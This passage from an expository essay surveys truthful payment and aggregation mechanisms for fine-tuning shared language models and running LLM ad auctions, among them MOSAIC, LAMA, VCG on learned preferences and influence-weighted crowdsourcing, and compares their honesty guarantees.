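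Soumalias and colleagues derive the payments from cyclic monotonicity, which calls for a convex utility function whose slope for candidate yⱼ is qⱼ. That function is

Uᵢ = λ log Σⱼ bⱼ exp(R(yⱼ)/λ) + C

where C can't depend on advertiser i's report. Differentiating with respect to rᵢ(yⱼ) gives bⱼ exp(R(yⱼ)/λ) divided by the sum of all such terms, which is qⱼ. The advertiser pays its average reward under q minus Uᵢ.

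The theorem in the main text of their paper gives this formula with log bⱼ added to each exponential instead of inside the exponent, where it would multiply the exponential by bⱼ. In the brand example, the slope of the printed version would make the probability of a mention 1.003, which is impossible. The proof in the appendix has the term inside the exponent, so this looks like a misprint that doesn't affect the result.

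C assigns zero utility to an advertiser with no interest in any candidate, so the payments are identical to affine payments for choosing among the listed candidates. Fixing the list removes the difficulty that led Soumalias and colleagues to reject VCG. In the brand example, the advertiser pays 0.408 for a reply worth 0.902 to it on average.

### Who influences the list?

The proof holds for any given list, but advertisers can influence which replies get onto it. The platform's ordinary model seldom mentions brands, so in the preferred version of MOSAIC, the platform prompts the generating model to mention the advertisers and includes a short description that each advertiser supplies, such as "selling musical instruments".

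A description is in effect a second report, and the payments give advertisers no reason to make it truthful. Its influence fades only as the number of candidates grows, because the correction for π_gen is complete only in the limit. When the list is short, the description can determine whether an advertiser's brand appears among the candidates. Soumalias and colleagues recommend factual, easily verified descriptions and compare them to the text that companies optimise for search engines. The comparison suggests that advertisers would work on the wording even if the descriptions had to be true.

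### How many candidates are enough?

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC with the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 50 user queries, each with two advertisers and 25 random repetitions. They measured how probable the returned replies were under the ideal distribution. With descriptions, four candidates did better than twenty from the ordinary model. Twenty candidates with descriptions came close to the estimated score of the ideal distribution, and twenty were also enough with five or ten advertisers. Without descriptions, generating up to twenty candidates didn't raise the advertisers' rewards.

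This is weaker evidence of convergence than it may seem. The researchers couldn't sample from the ideal distribution, so they estimated its score from the probabilities the ordinary model assigns to its own replies. Two distributions can also have similar average scores without matching. The theoretical guarantee of a close match requires a number of candidates that grows with the square of the number of possible replies, far more than any platform could generate.

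On a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, generating one reply took 12 seconds and generating twenty took 60.5 seconds, about five times as long. The fivefold figure excludes the time the advertisers' models need to score the candidates. Ten replies took 30.5 seconds, so two processors generating ten each should produce all twenty in about that time. Calculating the payments took less than a hundredth of a second. A platform has to do this extra computation for every query, whereas fine-tuning takes a lot of computation once and adds none per reply. MOSAIC therefore suits advertising, where the participants change from one query to the next, better than it suits a group of hospitals that will use the same model thousands of times.

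### When the developer misreads the rewards

Even with exact training, the developer may work with inaccurate rewards. In Sun and colleagues' model, group i reports rᵢ but the developer trains on a noisy version, r̂ᵢ. The noise is independent across groups and changes no response's reward by more than ε. Sun and colleagues prove that, under an SW-Max rule with affine payments, group i can then gain at most 2wᵢε on average by misreporting its rewards.

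The proof compares the objective under group i's true rewards with the objective under the noisy ones. For any model, the two differ by at most wᵢε, because an average of rewards can't be off by more than the largest single error. If the group is honest, the developer picks the model that maximizes the noisy objective. The noise can make the truly best model look worse and the chosen model look better, each by at most wᵢε, so the chosen model's true objective is within 2wᵢε of the maximum. No lie can take the true objective above its maximum, so no lie gains more than 2wᵢε. The theorem mentions only lies about rewards, but this last step also covers lies about the group's size.

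With the KL penalty, the possible gain from misreporting is usually much smaller. The objective falls short of its maximum by λ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the best one. With noise of size ε, this shortfall is at most wᵢ²ε²/(2λ). For a one-member group with λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the general bound is 0.2 and the KL bound is 0.005. If the developer misreads group 1's rewards as (1, 0.5) in the running example, group 1 gets 0.001 less from reporting honestly than from its best possible report. For a large group, the general bound may be tighter.

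The assumption about ε is strong because it covers every possible response. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary text but badly wrong on unusual text, and reinforcement learning tends to push a model toward responses that the reward model overrates. Once ε reaches 0.5, the general bound equals wᵢ, the most that any model could be worth to the group, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the developer picks the best model according to the noisy rewards, so it doesn't cover training that fails to find the maximum. If training falls short of that maximum by up to η, the same argument gives a bound of 2wᵢε + η. For a small group among many, η may well be the larger term, because it is measured against the model's value to everyone.

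### Payments from a single run

Affine payments work only for rules that maximise a weighted sum. For other implementable rules, the developer can calculate a group's payment by gradually changing its report and adding up the effects, but each step needs its own training run. *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) shows that one run is enough in total. The method works for any rule that satisfies cyclic monotonicity and charges random amounts that are correct on average. It extends *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2010), which covers preferences that a single number can describe.

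Babaioff and colleagues assume that the organiser can scale any report down towards zero. Normalised rewards don't allow this, since half of (1, 0.4) is (0.5, 0.2), whose highest reward isn't 1. But under maximum normalisation the developer can soften the report towards indifference instead. Let rₜ(x) = 1 − t(1 − rᵢ(x)), so that t = 1 gives the actual report and t = 0 gives the same reward to every response. Let S(t) be the amount by which the model trained on rₜ falls short of a perfect reward of 1, on average, according to the group's actual report. For a one-member group that pays nothing if it is indifferent, the truthful payment is

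pᵢ = ∫₀¹ S(t) dt − S(1)

In the running example, the integral is 0.400 and S(1) is 0.359, which gives the familiar 0.041.

To avoid calculating the integral, the developer can occasionally train on a softened report. With a small probability μ, the developer draws t from a nearly uniform distribution, trains on rₜ and charges the group S(t)/μ − S(t). Otherwise, the developer trains on the actual report and pays the group S(1). Because the large charge occurs with probability μ, it adds about the integral of S to the average bill. Training on softened reports makes the model slightly worse on average, but the developer can make this loss as small as desired by reducing μ.

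The drawback is that the payments vary greatly. With μ = 0.01, group 1 would receive 0.36 in 99 cases out of 100 and pay about 40 in the remaining one, for a model that can't be worth more than 1 to it. The average payment is still about 0.04, but the standard deviation is about 4, and the variance grows in proportion to 1/μ. An advertiser that takes part in thousands of auctions a day might accept this because its gains and losses would largely cancel out, but a hospital that joins one training run would not.

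The method is most useful when the organiser can't repeat a run. Babaioff and colleagues developed it for auctions in which the platform learns how often users click on an advertisement only by showing it. A developer who trains on a fixed set of reward models can use extra compute to repeat a run and make the bills much less risky. For each group, the developer draws t at random, trains one extra model on the softened report and charges S(t) − S(1). In the running example, group 1's bill would then always be between 0 and 0.079.

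## What if groups report comparisons or bids instead of reward models?

Nobody can write down a reward for every response a language model might give, so in practice a group would report comparisons between responses. Some training methods use these comparisons without fitting a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for instance, adjusts the language model to make preferred responses more likely. Sun and colleagues leave open how to make such methods truthful. Their payments depend on how much each model is worth to a group, which comparisons don't specify.

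### What comparisons leave out

If a group always picks the response it likes better, its answers reveal only a ranking. Payments then can't make the training rule truthful, for the same reason they can't make the Borda count truthful.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by assuming that answers are noisy. A group picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

where β measures how consistent the group is. The stronger the preference, the more often the group picks A, so the frequencies carry information about strength. With β = 1, group 1 from the running example, whose rewards are (1, 0.4), would pick A 65 per cent of the time. But so would a group with β = 2 and half the difference in reward. The answers reveal only the product of β and the difference. Economists call this a problem of identification, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning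 for Economics*, describes as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well.

If the developer guesses β wrong, a group does better by answering dishonestly. Suppose group 1 has β = 2 but the developer assumes β = 1. If the group answers honestly, it picks A 77 per cent of the time, and the developer infers a reward difference of 1.2 instead of 0.6. The developer then trains the model and charges group 1 as if the group were twice its size, which gives it a utility of 0.555. By picking A only 65 per cent of the time, it would get 0.600. Maximum normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the highest reward but not how far the other rewards fall below it.

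Comparisons also can't detect an amount added to all of a group's rewards. Affine payments don't depend on that amount, but individual rationality does.

### VCG payments on learned preferences

Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, combine comparisons with payments. Their application is an electricity grid, whose operator pays households to shift their heating and cooling. Each household has a private cost for every possible plan, and the operator wants the plan with the lowest total cost. Costs are weighted sums of d known features, and only the household knows its weights. The mechanism works as follows:

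1. The operator chooses K pairs of plans that together give the most information about the weights.
2. Each household says which plan in each pair it prefers.
3. The operator estimates each household's weights from that household's answers alone.
4. It picks the plan with the lowest estimated total cost and pays each household a VCG payment based on the others' estimated costs.

The guarantee is approximate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no household can gain more than ε by answering dishonestly, whatever the others answer, and ε is of order

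d √(log(1/δ) / K)

if we leave out further logarithms. Asking four times as many questions therefore roughly halves the possible gain. An honest household may end up with negative utility, but by no more than ε, provided some plan costs it nothing.

The proof resembles the one for noisy rewards, with estimation error in place of the noise. Step 3 is essential because it prevents a household from changing the estimates of other people's costs on which its payment depends. Training one reward model on everyone's comparisons would remove this protection.

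The argument would carry over from electricity to a shared language model if each group's reward were a weighted sum of known features. But for d features, the theorem requires more than d(d + 1)/2 comparisons from each group. With ten features, such as brevity and formality, that means at least 56. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B typically computes its score from 4,096 features, which would require more than eight million comparisons from each group.

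Landolt and colleagues tested the mechanism on simulated households with cost weights between 0.1 and 0.5. One household answered as if its weights were higher or lower than its true weights. The table shows its largest gain in any run, with about 1,000 comparisons per household. Under the alternative, pay-as-bid, the operator pays each household its estimated cost.

| Amount added to the true weights | Largest gain, pay-as-bid | Largest gain, VCG |
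|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

Bidders clearly gain by exaggerating their costs under pay-as-bid. Under VCG, some lies still brought small gains in the luckiest run, which an approximate guarantee allows.

A second version runs over many rounds and alternates between asking questions and carrying out plans. Households receive a fixed amount while they answer, so their answers affect only what happens later. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average gain per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

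### Putting a price on an answer

These results assume that the operator knows β. In an appendix, Landolt and colleagues show how to estimate it by offering a household the same plan twice, with different payments. If one payment is a dollar higher, the household should choose that offer 73 per cent of the time when β = 1 and 88 per cent when β = 2.

I doubt this particular question would work, since almost anyone will take the extra dollar every time. The household would then look perfectly consistent, even if it finds real choices between plans difficult.

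It is more informative to ask groups to weigh money against a change in the outcome, such as asking a hospital whether it would rather have the more formal model or the plainer one with £100 off its bill. The same formula covers these questions, and the answers express the preference directly in money.

### Paying in influence

Money isn't the only possible reward. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, reward honest workers with more influence over later training. Their method applies to questions that have a right answer. A navigation service might ask drivers whether a route is congested and show them two responses, one saying yes and the other no. Each worker reports the probability that the first response is right. The platform averages the reports, giving some workers more weight than others, and fine-tunes its model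 on the result with DPO. Later it checks the truth, for example with data from road sensors, and multiplies each worker's weight by

1 − α (r − o)²

where r is the reported probability, o is 1 if the first response was right and 0 if not, and α is a small step size. (With several questions per round, the platform averages the squared errors.)

If a worker believes the probability is q, the expected squared error from reporting r is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when r = q. A worker who believes 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from an honest report and 0.30 from reporting 1. This result depends on the exact form of the penalty. Hedge, a standard learning method, instead multiplies the weight by exp(−η(r − o)²), and with η = 1 the same worker would do best to report about 0.81.

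This is Rochet's condition again, with beliefs in place of rewards. The convex function is the expected multiplier from reporting honestly, 1 − αq(1 − q).

The guarantee is that honesty maximises a worker's expected total weight over all T rounds. It has two hidden requirements. First, the outcome of one question must reveal nothing about how predictable later ones will be. If congestion tonight made next week's traffic easier to forecast, weight would be worth more after congestion, and workers would overstate the chance of it. Second, workers must care about their own weight rather than their share of the total, although the share determines their influence on the model. A worker who wants a larger share has to consider when the others are likely to be wrong.

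Hao and Duan also prove that, with N honest workers over T rounds, the platform's total squared error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five workers and 500 rounds, this is about 60, or 0.12 per round. In a simulation of that size, the most accurate worker ended with more than 90 per cent of the weight. If the platform's checks are wrong with probability up to ε, a worker's best report differs from the truth by at most ε.

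They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was in use. Over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test prompts, their method had the highest win rate of the methods compared. The win rate counts the prompts that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original gets wrong, but doesn't subtract those where the reverse happens, so it may overstate the improvement.

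The method works only when a question has a right answer, which is a serious restriction. No measurement can establish how humorous an assistant ought to be, so the method can't settle disagreements between groups that want different things.

### Bidding a single number

In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), each participant submits its own language model and a bid, which is a single number. The auction generates text one token at a time by combining the participants' probabilities for the next token, giving more influence to higher bids. One way to combine them is an average weighted by the bids.

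The auction doesn't require participants to put a value on a text. It assumes only that a participant prefers one set of probabilities to another if every token's probability is closer to the one in its own model, without overshooting. The rule for combining participants' probabilities is monotone if raising a bid always moves the result closer to the bidder's model in this sense. Monotonicity makes a second-price rule possible. For a given random draw, a participant pays the lowest bid that would have produced the same token, or nothing if its bid made no difference.

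The weighted average is monotone, because a higher bid moves every probability towards the bidder's own. A weighted geometric mean may not be monotone. Suppose two participants give three tokens the probabilities (0.89, 0.01, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.89, 0.1). With equal bids, the geometric mean gives the third token a probability of about 0.35, though both participants want 0.1.

Since a bid is a single number, payments can make bidding truthful whenever the rule is monotone, as in Myerson's auctions. But participants also submit a model, and the payments don't make that report truthful. Suppose the next token is A or B. Participant 1's model gives A a probability of 0.8, participant 2's gives it 0.2, and both bid 1. The weighted average is 0.5, and participant 1 pays 0.116 on average. If participant 1 instead submits a model that always produces A and lowers its bid to 0.6, the average is still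 0.5, but its expected payment falls to 0.076. Participant 1 can therefore get the same probabilities at two different prices, so by the price-list argument the auction can't be truthful about models and bids together.

### Reporting values token by token

The auction of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, also works one token at a time but asks for much more. They call it the Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction, or LAMA. One advertiser eventually wins a sponsored link in the reply, and only the winner gets any value from it. At each point in the text, every advertiser reports what each possible next token would be worth to it, taking into account how the reply might continue. If s is the text so far, the honest value is

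Vᵢ(s) = λ log Σ_y π₀(y | s) exp(rᵢ(y)/λ)

where y runs over the complete replies that begin with s, and λ is again the strength of the KL penalty.

The platform keeps a probability that each advertiser will win. For each token, it draws an advertiser from these probabilities and samples from the model that would be best for that advertiser alone. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, so advertisers whose models gave the token a relatively high probability become more likely to win. Once the reply is complete, the platform draws the winner.

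An advertiser that reports repeatedly has many chances to lie. For example, it could lower all its reported values by the same amount at the last token. It would then pay less without changing the text or its own chance of winning. LAMA prevents this with a consistency rule. The values an advertiser reports for the next tokens, combined by the formula above, must equal the value it has already reported for the text so far. To check this, the platform needs to store only one number per advertiser.

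Consistent reports amount to a single set of rewards for complete replies. The probability that the auction produces reply y and picks advertiser i as the winner is then proportional to

π₀(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/λ)

These probabilities are the slopes of a convex function, as under the KL penalty, except that each outcome is now a reply and a winner, so there are payments that make the rule truthful. LAMA charges each advertiser an entry fee, then charges or refunds it as its prospects change. The intermediate terms cancel in the total, and an advertiser with no interest in any reply ends up with a utility of exactly zero, as in MOSAIC.

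Liu and colleagues prove that the auction is "Markov DSIC", meaning that an advertiser that has been honest so far can't raise its expected utility by lying at a later token, whatever consistent reports the others make based on the visible text. If rewards are non-negative, an honest advertiser also never expects a loss. In a version where only the winner pays, no honest advertiser loses in any outcome.

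Suppose each reply is a single token, A or B, both equally likely at first, and λ = 1. Two advertisers have rewards of (1, 0.4) and (0, 1) for A and B. If both are honest, advertiser 1 wins 53 per cent of the time and has a utility of 0.327. If it claims B is worthless to it, its utility falls to 0.317.

The theorem requires exact values, which no advertiser could realistically calculate, so Liu and colleagues let the platform learn them. Comparisons between replies show how an advertiser's value changes from token to token, but they don't determine its overall level. Adding the same amount to all of an advertiser's rewards raises its chance of winning, so the platform has to estimate that level separately, using numerical rewards. Comparisons therefore don't replace values in this design. An advertiser might still use its campaign description or feedback to influence what the platform learns.

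The main experiment ran the language model Qwen3-14B on commercial search queries about workouts, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each topic. A separate model predicted what each reply was worth. The strongest simple alternative was a second-price auction among replies written for each advertiser.

| Method | Welfare after penalty | Revenue | Value to winner | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
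| Second-price auction | 0.508 | 0.750 | 0.825 | 65.6 |
| MOSAIC | 0.439 | 0.527 | 0.555 | 60.4 |
| LAMA | 0.521 | 0.831 | 0.857 | 66.5 |

LAMA's lead over MOSAIC is large, but its lead in welfare over the second-price auction is small. Advertisers under LAMA also pay 97 per cent of the value they receive, which leaves them with very little. The platform supplied the reports used to produce these figures, so they are not evidence of whether advertisers would report honestly.

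### How the guarantees compare

| Design | Report | Form of payment | Honesty guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landolt and colleagues | Choices between pairs | VCG payments from estimated costs | Approximate, with high probability |
| Hao and Duan | Probability that a response is right | Weight in later rounds | Exact on average over all rounds, for workers who want only weight |
| Duetting and colleagues | A language model and a bid | Lowest bid that gives the same token | For the bid only |
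| Liu and colleagues | Value of every possible next token | Entry fee, then charges and refunds | Exact at every token, if values are exact |

Only LAMA satisfies the exact condition for payments over full reward vectors. Its consistency rule limits what an advertiser can misreport later, but the advertiser can still claim any rewards at the start. Duetting and colleagues treat the submitted model as fixed, which narrows the problem much further by reducing private information to one number. The crowdsourcing method satisfies the condition for beliefs, but a worker who cared about the trained model itself might accept a lower weight to skew it. For example, a driver might want other cars kept off a favourite route.

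Landolt and colleagues guarantee only approximate honesty, because their payments are exact only for the estimated costs. Their design is still the best fit for hospitals sharing a model, because hospital staff can compare two answers far more easily than they can value every possible next word, and their disagreements have no right answer to check against. But each hospital must answer enough questions to make the remaining gain from lying too small to bother with.
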